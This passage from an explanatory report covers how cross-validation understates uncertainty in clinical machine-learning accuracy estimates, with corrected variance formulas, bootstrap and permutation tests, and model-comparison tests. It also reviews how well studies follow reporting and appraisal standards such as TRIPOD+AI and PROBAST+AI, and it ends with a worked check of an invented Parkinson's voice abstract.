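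Varoquaux used simulations to measure how much this formula understates the uncertainty. He generated two groups of cases that a linear support-vector machine could tell apart with 75% accuracy, cross-validated the classifier, and compared the estimated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, using both leave-one-out and 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the data for testing. The table gives the range around the true accuracy that contains 90% of the estimates, first as predicted by the formula and then as observed in the simulations.

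| Samples | Leave-one-out: formula | Leave-one-out: observed | 50 splits: formula | 50 splits: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

The 50 splits gave better estimates than leave-one-out but a much worse error bar, about a quarter of its proper width. The formula treats the 50 test sets as separate groups of people, but they all come from the same 100 cases.

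Leave-one-out tests each case only once, and its formula gives almost the same error as the binomial law, about 7 points for 100 cases. The observed error was 10 points, because the models also vary with the training data. But most of the error comes from the cases themselves. When Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, which learns nothing from the sample, he got very similar errors.

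He reports errors of the same size on real brain images. He and his colleagues cross-validated a model on half of each dataset and checked the estimate against the other half. One estimate in twenty was at least 10 points too high, and one in twenty was at least 10 points too low. The second half was a limited sample, so some of that error comes from the check rather than from cross-validation. The gaps between the two test scores in the schizophrenia contest also suggest errors of about this size.

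Varoquaux suggests using rough bounds in place of the spread across folds: ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. He warns that these bounds can be too narrow if the observations are correlated or the classifier is unstable.

### The corrected variance

A formula from 1999 adjusts the standard error for the overlap. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, start from J scores that each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another. The variance of their average is

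σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

If J cross-validation scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. Averaging more scores shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The correlation also makes the scores vary less than independent ones would, so their sample variance S² estimates σ²(1 − ρ) instead of σ². The variance of the mean can therefore be estimated as S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

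The data do not reveal ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with the share of the data in the test set. The corrected variance is then

S² × (1/J + test size/training size).

In ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, the number of test results, J, is 100, and each test set is one ninth the size of its training set. The corrected formula multiplies the sample variance by 0.01 + 0.111 = 0.121, while the usual formula multiplies it by 0.01. The corrected standard error is therefore √12.1, or about 3.5, times as large.

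| Scheme | 1/J | 1/J + test/training | Factor by which the standard error grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold, once | 0.200 | 0.450 | 1.5 |
| Ten-fold, once | 0.100 | 0.211 | 1.5 |
| Ten-fold, 10 repetitions | 0.010 | 0.121 | 3.5 |
| Ten-fold, 100 repetitions | 0.001 | 0.112 | 10.6 |

In the hospital team's data, each fold has 12 patients. At an accuracy of 80%, the fold scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The corrected formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points and a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%, compared with 1.1 points and about 78% to 82% from the usual formula.

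The binomial formula gives nearly the same standard error for 120 patients, 3.7 points. The two agree because the correction assumes that a model's error on a patient depends on the patient and the number of training cases, but not on which cases they were. If that were true, cross-validated accuracy would be a simple count over 120 patients. The correction therefore removes the false precision gained by repetition, but it allows little for differences between training sets. The true variance can be higher, as in Varoquaux's simulation, and Nadeau and Bengio say that their estimate can err in either direction. They derived it for repeated random splits, so applying it to repeated k-fold cross-validation, as medical studies now do, is a further approximation.

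To test the formula, they drew 500 samples of 300 examples each from 20,000 records of printed letters and ran several tests at the 10% level. The ordinary t-test on repeated splits rejected far more than 10% of true null hypotheses. The corrected test was accurate or slightly cautious in its intended setting, where nine tenths of the data are used for training. Using more than 15 splits barely improved its ability to detect real differences.

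### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every possible distribution of the data. The variance depends on three numbers: the variance of a single patient's error (a₁), the covariance between the errors of two patients in the same fold (a₂), and the covariance between the errors of two patients in different folds (a₃). For n patients and K folds it is

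[a₁ + (n/K − 1) × a₂ + (n − n/K) × a₃] / n.

The usual standard error formula sets a₂ and a₃ to zero. For the hospital team, a₁ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a₃ counts 108 times. If both covariances were 0.001, the correlation between two patients' errors would be 0.6%, but the standard error would rise from 3.7 to 4.8 points.

A single dataset gives no way to detect such a small covariance. If the shared training patients make all the models slightly worse, errors rise in every fold, just as they would if the disease were slightly harder to diagnose. Estimates therefore need either an assumption, like Nadeau and Bengio's, or extra computation.

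Bates and colleagues measured the effect on confidence intervals in a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, of which four mattered. They fitted a logistic regression with a fixed penalty and formed intervals from the 90 individual errors, as one would with independent patients. The intervals were meant to miss the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. The simulation involved no repetition or tuning, so the whole shortfall came from the covariances.

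Their remedy estimates the error of cross-validation by running it on part of the data and checking it against the rest:

1. Set one of ten folds aside, and cross-validate on the other nine.
2. Train a model on those nine folds and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two results.
4. Subtract the variance that the fold's score would have from its limited number of patients alone.
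5. Repeat this for every fold and for many random divisions, and average.

The average estimates the squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the usual standard error. Bates and colleagues call the procedure nested cross-validation, but it has a different purpose from the nested cross-validation used for tuning. They repeat it 200 times, which with ten folds takes 20,000 model fits.

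The table shows how often intervals meant to miss the fitted model's true error 10% of the time actually missed it. For the single split, the researchers trained the model on 80% of the cases, tested it on the other 20%, and then refitted it on all the cases.

| Simulated data | Ordinary cross-validation | Bates and colleagues' method | Single split | Width of their interval relative to ordinary |
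|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 independent features | 28% | 13% | 16% | 1.5 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% | 1.8 |

Single-split intervals were about 2.2 times as wide as ordinary cross-validation intervals because they used only a fifth of the cases, and they still missed the true value more often than the new method's intervals did. The new method helped most with few cases and many features, which is usual for gene activity or image features. For ordinary regression with 20 features, the standard interval became adequate at about 400 cases.

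### Resampling the patients

A cheaper option is to bootstrap the predictions that cross-validation has already produced:

1. Draw 120 patients with replacement, taking all the records of each patient drawn.
2. Calculate the accuracy or AUC on the drawn patients.
3. Repeat this some 2,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

When a team resamples the results of repeated cross-validation to calculate an interval, it has to draw each patient together with all of that patient's predictions. Otherwise it counts each patient more than once, as Singh and colleagues did when they calculated an interval for 681 heart patients as if there were 6,810.

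The procedure needs no new model fits and also works when patients have several recordings. But the predictions stay fixed, so the interval leaves out the variation from training on other patients. For the hospital team, this interval would be close to the binomial one, from 73% to 87%.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* used both this bootstrap and the corrected variance to assess how much splitting by recording inflates the AUC on the Parkinson's voice data. The bootstrap of the pooled predictions gave an inflation of 0.200, with a 95% interval of 0.087 to 0.330. The corrected t-test on the fold averages gave 0.175, with an interval of −0.021 to 0.371. The t-test's p-value was 0.039 even though the interval includes zero, because the test was one-sided and the interval two-sided.

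The bootstrap ignores differences between training sets, and its results here depend on only eight healthy people. The corrected test uses AUCs that vary widely because each fold contains only one or two healthy people. The two methods disagreed even more on the symptom scores of the 42 home-monitored patients, where the interval for the inflation in R² ran from 0.138 to 0.225 with the bootstrap and from −0.014 to 0.743 with the corrected test. A team that reports only one of these intervals should name the method, since readers could draw different conclusions from the same data depending on which was used.

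### Permutation tests

A permutation test checks whether a model has learned any signal. The team shuffles the diagnoses among the patients, reruns the entire pipeline, and records the cross-validated score. It repeats this many times and counts how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

The shuffled scores include the covariances between folds because every shuffle uses the same overlapping training sets. These scores can vary widely. In the Parkinson's blood data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis used a permutation test to check whether gene activity could distinguish two recruitment waves among 40 patients. The shuffled AUCs averaged 0.515, but one in twenty reached 0.703, so a reader who takes an AUC of 0.70 from 40 patients as solid evidence would wrongly accept about one in twenty datasets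 with no real signal. The real AUC was 0.882, higher than all 100 shuffled ones.

With 100 shuffles the p-value cannot be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01, however strong the signal. Steinert and colleagues write that a good approximation needs at least 999 shuffles, though they used 25 to 100 to save time. The hospital team would need about 500,000 fits to run 999 shuffles of a nested cross-validation with 505 fits, and 2.5 million to repeat each cross-validation five times. This is feasible for a regression on ten predictors but not for a neural network trained on scans.

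Steinert and colleagues also measured how the test behaves in small samples. They predicted students' answers to a physics question from their other answers and scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. They ran nested cross-validation five times with different seeds.

| Cases | Lowest and highest score over five seeds | Average p-value, single runs | p-value, five runs averaged |
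|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.00–0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.29–0.52 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 515 | 0.32–0.40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 25 students, one seed gave a score of 0.40, higher than the average on all 515, but the test correctly showed that the evidence was weak. Averaging over seeds also made the test more sensitive by reducing the noise from dividing the data into folds. The sample size needed depends on the strength of the signal. On an easy task using a breast cancer dataset, 25 cases gave p = 0.02, the lowest value possible with 50 shuffles. On simulated data where even a perfect classifier would be only about 62% accurate, the average p-value did not fall below 0.05 until there were about 230 cases.

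The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the measurements had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Steinert and colleagues wrongly describe it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true and as a guide to whether the result will generalise. An accuracy of 60% on 120 patients split evenly between two classes gives a p-value of about 0.02 under the binomial distribution, but the model would still be useless in a clinic. A model that identifies the hospital instead of the disease can also produce a small p-value. A permutation test can show that a result is probably not due to luck, but the paper still needs an interval for the accuracy.

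Few researchers ran permutation tests when Varoquaux searched the literature. About 15% of the recent articles he found on decoding brain scans mentioned permutations.

### Comparing two models

Papers often claim that a new model beats an old one. The comparison should use the same folds for both models, because they then face the same easy and difficult patients, and much of the noise cancels out. Three tests are common:

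- The corrected t-test takes the difference between the two models' scores in each fold and applies Nadeau and Bengio's variance to the average difference.
- McNemar's test counts the patients whom only one of the models classified correctly. If model A alone is right for 14 of the 120 patients and model B alone for 6, the test gives a p-value of about 0.07, although A's accuracy is almost 7 points higher.
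- DeLong's test compares two AUCs calculated on the same patients.

The choice of statistical test and cross-validation settings can determine whether two models appear to differ significantly in accuracy. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues showed this in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models* by comparing two models, neither of which was designed to be better. They trained a logistic regression in each fold and made two copies, adding a small random vector to the coefficients of one and subtracting it from those of the other. They used brain scans from three public collections to detect Alzheimer's disease (444 people), detect autism (600 people) and predict the sex of children (1,000 people). They ran the comparison 100 times for each combination of number of folds (2 to 50) and number of repetitions (1 to 10).

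With the ordinary t-test, repeating the cross-validation more times made a significant result more likely. In the children's data, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant results by 0.49 on average, while going from two folds to 50 raised it by 0.07. The corrected t-test gave higher p-values, but its results still varied with the settings. The results of McNemar's and DeLong's tests, which use the pooled predictions of a single run, depended less on the number of folds.

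Some of these significant results may not have been false alarms, because the researchers used the same random vector in every fold, which could have made one copy slightly more accurate than the other. The corrected test is sensitive to the settings partly because two folds without repetition give only two differences. A t-test on two values reaches significance only if their average is at least 12.7 standard errors from zero, so it detects almost nothing. Adding folds makes the test usable. The ordinary t-test is still unsuitable, because it will eventually show a significant difference between almost any two models if a team repeats the cross-validation often enough.

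Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared five real classifiers using 25 cross-validation settings and four tests, making 100 comparisons for each pair. On the children's data, every pair differed significantly in at least one comparison but none in all 100. On the Alzheimer's data, the classifiers' average accuracies were all between 78% and 80%, yet some combinations of setting and test still gave a significant difference. A team that wanted to show that its model was better could search for such a combination, and few reviewers would question a choice such as 25 folds and six repetitions.

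They recommend using McNemar's or DeLong's test consistently and deciding in advance how large a gain in accuracy would matter, for instance 5 points. But Nadeau and Bengio found that a test closely related to McNemar's, applied to a single split, too often detected a difference between learning methods when there was none. Such tests treat the fitted models as fixed, so they can support the claim that one model classifies patients better than another. A claim that one method is better must also account for how results would vary if the models were trained on other patients, which the corrected t-test at least attempts to do. DeLong's test on pooled predictions is also distorted when folds contain different shares of sick people.

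The threshold is the more useful part of the advice, because a difference of one percentage point between two models on 120 patients is about one person. If the team fixes the number of folds, the number of repetitions and the statistical test before it sees any results, it also can't search for the combination that gives the best result.

### The accuracy of one particular model

All the intervals so far centre on an estimate that describes the pipeline better than it describes the fitted model. Bates and colleagues proved this for least-squares regression. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes, while the true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients. When the noise is normally distributed, the residuals and coefficients are independent given the patients' measurements. A low cross-validated error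 therefore does not indicate that the fitted coefficients are unusually accurate.

An interval for one model's accuracy has to be wider than one for the pipeline's average because it must also cover the variation between models. Bates and colleagues' method is meant to cover the fitted model's accuracy, since they had no way to estimate the corresponding error for the average. In their simulations, cross-validation gave a little information about the specific model with logistic regression and weakly tracked the model's error with penalised regression.

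A single untouched split, by contrast, measures the right model, but on few patients. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model from one designated split, then repeats the split many times and trains a new model each time. The other models' results show what accuracy is typical and how much models differ, and the method uses them to pull the designated model's result towards the typical one.

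In the simpler of their two versions, the estimate is a weighted average of the single-split result, with weight 1/σ², and the average over all splits, with weight 1/τ². Here σ is the standard error of the single-split result, and τ is the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies. Suppose the hospital team's model scored 87.5% on its 24 test patients, with σ = 6.8 points, and the average over 40 splits was 79%. If τ is 3 points, the single result gets about one sixth of the weight and the estimate is 80.4%, which removes most of the advantage of a lucky split. The single result would get most of the weight if the models' true accuracies varied widely and the test set were large.

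In simulations with 150 cases, the average over splits was the better estimate when the test set was small, and the single split was better when the test set was large. The combined estimate was at least about as good as the better of the two. The gain was modest in the one real dataset, hourly bicycle rentals, where 300 records served as the study and the other 17,079 were used to calculate the true value. With 80 training records, the combined estimate's average error was about 6% lower than that of either simple method.

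The intervals come from the other version, a Bayesian model that also allows for uncertainty in the average. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time for a continuous outcome, 85% to 93% for an AUC, and 93% to 96% in the bicycle data. The method assumes that the models' true accuracies are independent draws from a normal distribution, although the models are trained on overlapping sets of patients. Pan and colleagues did not test the method on medical data.

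The estimate applies only to the model trained on the designated 96 patients, not to one retrained on all 120.

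## What reporting standards require and whether studies comply

To judge an accuracy of 88%, a reader has to know how many patients the team tested, how it divided the data and what choices it made during the study. Reporting guidelines list what authors should disclose about these steps, and appraisal tools give readers questions to help them decide how far to trust the result. For medical prediction models, the main guideline is TRIPOD and the main appraisal tool is PROBAST, and many of the same methodologists worked on both.

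### TRIPOD and its types of study

Collins, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, list 22 items they consider essential in any paper that develops or tests a prediction model. A paper should explain how the study size was chosen (item 8) and describe all model-building procedures, including any predictor selection, and the method of internal validation (item 10b). It should also report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis (item 14a) and performance measures with confidence intervals (item 16).

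The 2015 statement also sorts studies by how the authors tested the model:

| Type | Patients used to test the model |
|---|---|
| 1a | The same patients who trained it |
| 1b | The same dataset, by resampling (cross-validation or the bootstrap) |
| 2a | A part of the dataset held out at random |
| 2b | A part held out by time or place |
| 3 | A separate dataset, for example from another study |
| 4 | A separate dataset, for a model that somebody has already published |

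Type 2a does not rank above type 1b despite its higher number, because a random split wastes data when the dataset is small. Collins and colleagues consider type 2b a stronger test than 2a, since patients from another year or hospital differ in ways that a random split cannot reproduce. The hospital team with 96 training and 24 test patients ran a type 2a study and would have done better with type 1b.

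No item in the TRIPOD checklist requires cross-validation. TRIPOD does not prescribe how to develop or validate a model, and it is not meant for measuring a study's quality. It recommends that every development study include some form of internal validation, but a random split counts as one. A paper can therefore satisfy all 22 items and still report an accuracy estimate based on only 24 test patients.

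### What TRIPOD+AI asks of a single split

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist in April 2024 with an extended version that has 27 items and 52 sub-items and applies to both regression and machine learning. The table shows how the hospital team could answer the items most relevant to its result if it had tuned a penalised regression using only the training data.

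| Item | What authors should report | The hospital team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | How they arrived at the study size, and why it was sufficient, separately for development and evaluation | All 120 eligible patients; no calculation |
| 12a | How they used the data, including any partitioning | Random split, 96 for training and 24 for testing |
| 12c | Type of model, all building steps, tuning, internal validation | Penalty chosen by five-fold cross-validation in the 96; one test on the 24 |
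| 21 | Participants and outcome events in each analysis | 48 sick among the 96, 12 sick among the 24 |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals | Accuracy 87.5% (95% interval 69% to 96%) |
| 26 | Limitations, including sample size and overfitting, and their effects | Small test set from one hospital |

Only the answer to item 10 falls short. The 2015 version required an explanation of how the number of patients was reached, and "all the patients we had" was acceptable. The 2024 version requires a justification that the number was large enough to answer the research question. That is hard to justify with 12 sick patients in the test set, when Steyerberg recommends at least 100. The interval in item 23a is also useful, because a range of 69% to 96% looks much less impressive than the 88% in the title.

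Other items can expose leakage. Item 9a covers any selection of predictors before model building, so a team that picked 50 genes using everyone's diagnosis would have to disclose it. Item 21 covers the number of participants, which should stop a team from presenting 600 recordings of 120 people as a sample of 600. In their glossary, Collins and colleagues also write that no participant should be in both the training and the evaluation data. The separate checklist for abstracts includes the number of participants and events, the method of internal validation, and performance with confidence intervals, so an abstract that gives only "88% accurate" does not comply.

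But the hospital team could give every answer in the table truthfully after trying 20 random seeds and keeping the best. No sub-item requires authors to report how many data splits they tried. A strict reader could count the seed search among the "model building steps" of item 12c, but a team that regards the seed as a technical detail would probably not mention it. A protocol written in advance or published code, which the open science items cover, might reveal the search. However, authors also comply with these items by stating that they prepared no protocol or did not register the study.

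### What PROBAST+AI asks a sceptical reader

The appraisal tool PROBAST was published in 2019 with 20 questions. In March 2025, Moons and colleagues updated it as PROBAST+AI, which assesses a model's development separately from its evaluation. Sixteen questions cover quality, meaning how well the researchers built the model. Another 18 cover risk of bias, meaning whether the reported performance is likely to be systematically wrong. A model can therefore rate well on one and poorly on the other.

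The questions on data analysis cover most of the errors described in the earlier sections:

| What the researchers did | Question in the evaluation part | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scored the model only on its training patients | Did they avoid relying on apparent performance alone? | No |
| Tested once on 24 untouched patients | Was there evidence of a reasonable sample size? | Probably no |
| Split 600 recordings of 120 people at random | "was there evidence that data leakage was avoided?" | No |
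| Chose genes on all patients, then cross-validated | "were all model development steps replicated in the resampling process?" | No |
| Reported the best of 20 seeds | None asks directly | – |

In the development part, one question is about whether the researchers used methods to address overfitting, and another is about whether the sample size was reasonable. None of the 34 questions is about whether they should have used cross-validation instead of a single split.

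The tool is better suited to assessing leakage than noise, because it defines bias as systematic error. Moons and colleagues warn against confusing bias with imprecision, which they describe as wide confidence intervals from a small evaluation sample. By that definition, the main problem with a single untouched split is imprecision. Because the tool includes a question about sample size, imprecision still affects the risk-of-bias rating. A high rating can therefore mean either that the reported accuracy is probably too high or only that it is very uncertain.

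Readers answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information, then use the answers to make a judgement rather than calculate a score. A single "no" does not automatically condemn the study. The tool also allows readers to lower a high rating when a study has no external validation but developed its model on a large dataset and validated it internally.

### Other checklists and device regulators

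Collins and colleagues list other checklists for particular kinds of study, including STARD-AI for the diagnostic accuracy of AI-based tests and CLAIM for AI in medical imaging. CLAIM includes an item on the level at which the data partitions are disjoint, such as image, patient or institution, which would reveal many record-level splits. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for machine learning in any science, has a group of questions on leakage. A diagnostic classifier trained on scans could fall under all three checklists, and authors may not know which to follow.

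In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that training and test sets should be independent, taking into account any shared patients, equipment or sites. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a version of the principles in January 2025. The principles set no minimum number of test patients and include no guidance on splitting a small dataset. Regulators review only the models that companies want to market, so checking most published classifiers is left to journals.

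### How studies fare under appraisal

Reviewers who apply these tools rate most studies poorly. In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) drew a random tenth of the PubMed records that matched their search for 2018 and 2019 and found 152 eligible machine learning studies. These studies had developed 1,429 models, but the reviewers assessed only the one each study recommended, along with 19 external validations. They rated 148 of the 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias.

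Diagnostic models did worse than prognostic ones. The reviewers rated 56 of the 58 newly developed diagnostic models (97%) at high risk, compared with 77 of the 94 prognostic ones (82%). The analysis was usually the reason:

| Aspect of the 152 developed models | Inadequate | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients with the outcome | 56% | 10% |
| Handling of overfitting and optimism | 39% | 11% |
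| Handling of missing data | 41% | 46% |
| Performance measures | 30% | 60% |

Only the first two rows concern the size of the study and its validation. A study can get a high rating because it dropped patients with missing blood values, which may have nothing to do with its split. The 87% therefore does not mean that 87% of the published accuracies are too high, and the reviewers did not measure how far off any of them was.

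The share of studies at high risk of bias was even higher for Parkinson's disease, where Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 259 of 264 classifier studies (98.1%) as high risk and none as low risk. The median accuracy was 95.3%. According to the review, specialists diagnose the disease with only about 80% to 84% accuracy, so some of the labels that the models reproduced so well were probably wrong. In 161 studies (61%), the authors did not state how doctors had made the diagnosis.

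The 98.1% depends heavily on two questions, whether a study had an external test set and whether its sample was large enough. The review adapted the 2019 version of PROBAST and rated a study at high risk if any single answer indicated a problem, including the lack of an external test set. Only 20 studies (7.6%) had one. The review also set its own sample-size thresholds, including at least 50 people overall, at least 20 in the smaller group, and at least 500 for a neural network trained directly on signals or images.

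| Questions counted | Studies at high risk of bias |
|---|---|
| All | 259 (98.1%) |
| All except external validation | 215 (81.4%) |
| All except sample size | 236 (89.4%) |
| All except both | 119 (45.1%) |

The last row is the most informative for readers who already know that the studies are small and were tested only on their own data. Nearly half the studies have some other defect, and almost all the rest report too little to rule one out. Pinto Neto and Pinho concentrated on the most cited papers of each kind, so the percentages describe prominent work and may not hold for the whole field. They also could not test whether studies at high risk report higher accuracies than others, because 259 of the 264 studies fell in one category.

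### How far two reviewers agree

Appraising a study requires judgement, and reviewers judge differently. *Machine learning prediction models in orthopedic surgery* reports that 41% of orthopaedic studies were at high risk of bias, less than half the share that Andaur Navarro and colleagues found with the same tool. The orthopaedic studies may have been better, but the reviewers who rated them may also have been more lenient.

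Pinto Neto and Pinho independently rated 31 studies to test their consistency. They gave the same overall rating to 30 of them, but this is weak evidence of consistency because nearly every study was at high risk. On individual questions they gave the same answer only 53% of the time. Many of the differences were between "no" and "probably no", which lead to the same rating. Others arose because papers omitted information. If a paper does not mention whether the researchers kept the test patients out of feature selection, one reviewer may conclude that they did not and another may record that there is no information.

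They had also used a language model to answer the questions beforehand. Its overall rating matched the final human rating in 45% of the studies. The model received only an extract of up to 8,000 characters from each paper, usually without the results tables, so the 45% reflects this set-up more than what language models can do.

Incomplete reporting makes studies harder to appraise. Reviewers could not tell how the model was validated in 26 of the Parkinson's studies (9.8%) because the description was unclear, and they could not judge the sample size in 57 (21.6%) because the papers gave no usable count of people. This is the best argument for a checklist that requires disclosure without prescribing methods, since reviewers cannot apply PROBAST to a paper that does not report how the data were split.

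### Hold-outs and cross-validation in current practice

The single split remains common despite the statisticians' advice, though its share varies widely between fields. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models*, a 2025 review, covers 97 models. Researchers randomly split the data for 38 of them (39%), cross-validated 21 (22%) and used the bootstrap for 18 (19%). Most of these models were ordinary regressions, for which the bootstrap works well. None of the externally validated models used machine learning.

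*Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding* reports that 137 (73%) of 188 studies of AI for surgical video used a hold-out and 39 (21%) used cross-validation. In the review of voice disorders, cross-validation was about twice as common as the hold-out. Computing time is one likely reason for the difference, since a video model may take days to train and a classifier of voice features takes seconds.

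The surgical review also shows that the unit by which researchers split the data may matter more than whether they use hold-out or cross-validation. Researchers split the data by patient in 109 studies and by video frame, the equivalent of a record-level split, in 56 (30%). The split was unclear in another 23. Researchers were still splitting by record eight years after Saeb and colleagues publicized the error.

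In a review of Parkinson's disease studies, Pinto Neto and Pinho found that the usual decline of accuracy with sample size depended on the validation method. The rank correlation between accuracy and sample size was −0.38 among studies whose main evaluation was cross-validation and −0.01 among those with a single hold-out (p = 0.02 for the difference). Selecting features or tuning models outside the folds would produce such a decline in the cross-validation studies. Selective publication of hold-out results that were high by chance should also produce one in the hold-out studies, and it is not clear why Pinto Neto and Pinho found none. Many of the hold-out studies may have split images or recordings instead of people, in which case the number of participants would be a poor guide to the noise in the test results. Pinto Neto and Pinho did not record how researchers tuned their models or whether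 they gave confidence intervals, so the review cannot determine why the two groups differ.

### Reporting before and after TRIPOD

If the guideline had changed practice, papers written after 2015 should report more of its items than earlier papers. Before 2015 the record was poor. Heus, Damen and colleagues, in *More than half of the TRIPOD items are inadequately reported*, gave their conclusion in the title, and their sample consisted of studies published before the launch. Later reviews arrive at similar levels:

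| Papers | Checklist | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015, several fields | TRIPOD | More than half of the items inadequately reported |
| 62 cancer studies with machine learning, 2019 | TRIPOD | Median 41% of items, range 10% to 67% |
| 31 COVID-19 studies with statistical models | TRIPOD | Mean 38% |
| 22 COVID-19 studies with machine learning | TRIPOD+AI | Mean 28% |

The cancer figures come from *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, in which only 12 of the 62 papers reported at least half of the items. Papers that both developed and validated a model reported a median of 49% of the items, compared with 38% for papers that only developed one. The COVID-19 figures come from *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a 2026 review.

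The gap between the two groups of COVID-19 studies is weak evidence for the claim in that title. The reviewers scored the statistical models against the 2015 checklist and the machine-learning models against its longer successor, which adds items on fairness, open science and patient involvement. Many of the studies probably came out before the longer checklist was published in April 2024, so their authors could not have known about the new items. A fair comparison would score both groups on the items the two checklists share.

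The table shows no overall improvement, but it is not a proper before-and-after comparison, because its rows cover different diseases and kinds of model and the reviewers used different scoring rules. Reporting may have improved within one field or journal while fast-growing areas with inexperienced authors pulled the average down. Partly so that reviewers can compare fields and follow changes over time, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, published online in December 2025) divides the new checklist into 37 main items and 136 elements with fixed scoring rules.

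Few authors use the guideline, which is also a simpler explanation for low adherence than the guideline being ineffective. Eleven medical journals published the 2015 TRIPOD statement, yet only 12 of 49 later orthopaedic machine-learning studies cited it. The orthopaedic review points out that none of the 11 was an orthopaedic journal, and that machine-learning researchers may have doubted whether TRIPOD applied to them. TRIPOD+AI addresses that doubt by explicitly covering machine learning.

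### Disclosure without enforcement

Critics of checklists can argue that disclosure does not improve a study, because researchers fill in the form after the work is finished, when a team with 24 test patients can only describe its split. The guidelines do not prescribe methods, which partly supports this argument, and the adherence figures suggest that many authors do not even make the required disclosures.

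The usual proposal is for journals to enforce reporting standards. Collins and colleagues ask editors to include TRIPOD+AI in their instructions, enforce it during submission and peer review, and require authors to submit a completed checklist with page or line numbers. They also ask funders to require a reporting plan in grant applications, which would reach researchers before they choose a study design. Andaur Navarro and colleagues would also lift word limits, and they suggest that journals could request an external validation at submission. That last measure goes beyond reporting and would exclude most of the current literature, including 92% of the Parkinson's studies.

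A checklist with line numbers shows an editor where a paper reports its sample size, but someone still has to judge whether 24 test patients are enough. *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I.-based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2022) proposes a scoring sheet for making such judgements during peer review. It has 35 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 70 points. The paper suggests rejecting submissions that score below 50, asking for major revision between 50 and 60, and accepting those above 60 with minor changes or none. The guidance for item M-7, on dividing the data, calls for a split by patient and stresses k-fold cross-validation for small datasets.

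Adding up points weakens the item, however. A paper that divided its scans at random, with the same patients on both sides, would lose at most 2 of 70 points on M-7. With full marks elsewhere, it could score 68 and need only minor revision, although its accuracy might be worthless. Kline and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a score of 0 on any item as grounds for major revision or rejection. But a score of 1, for a split that was described and then carried out badly, would not trigger that rule. Leakage needs its own rule, because good reporting on the other 34 items cannot compensate for it.

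It is still unknown whether journals that enforce a checklist publish more reliable accuracies. Finding out would require comparing their papers with those from similar journals that do not enforce one, or comparing papers from the same journal before and after enforcement began. The reviews above pool papers from many journals and cannot separate the effect of enforcement from differences between fields.

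Enforcement would work best on what a paper shows. A reviewer can insist on the number of people in the test set, a confidence interval and a description of where feature selection took place, and can reject the paper if these reveal problems, but cannot see the 19 random seeds that the authors tried and left out. To guard against this, journals could ask for a protocol dated before the analysis, which TRIPOD+AI requests but does not require, or for someone else to hold the test diagnoses, as in the contests on depression, schizophrenia and ADHD.

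## Checking a published accuracy claim

Most readers have only the published paper, and often only its abstract. They cannot rerun the analysis, but a little arithmetic can still test much of the claim. The abstract below is invented, though its numbers match a real public dataset, the Parkinson's voice collection in which 24 of the 32 people have the disease:

> We compared eight classifiers for detecting Parkinson's disease from 195 voice recordings of 32 people, using an 80/20 split. The best classifier reached an accuracy of 94.9%.

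The result would look normal in this field. Pinto Neto and Pinho found a median accuracy of 95.0% in voice studies, but 17 of the 44 studies used the same family of public voice collections, so agreement among the studies is weak confirmation.

### Step 1: recover the counts

A fifth of 195 recordings gives a test set of 39. If the classifier labelled 37 of them correctly, its accuracy was 94.9%. With 36 correct it would have been 92.3%, and with 38, 97.4%. Each recording changes the accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points, so most percentages are impossible on a single test set of this size. A team that reported 95.5% must have averaged several splits, used a different test set or made a mistake.

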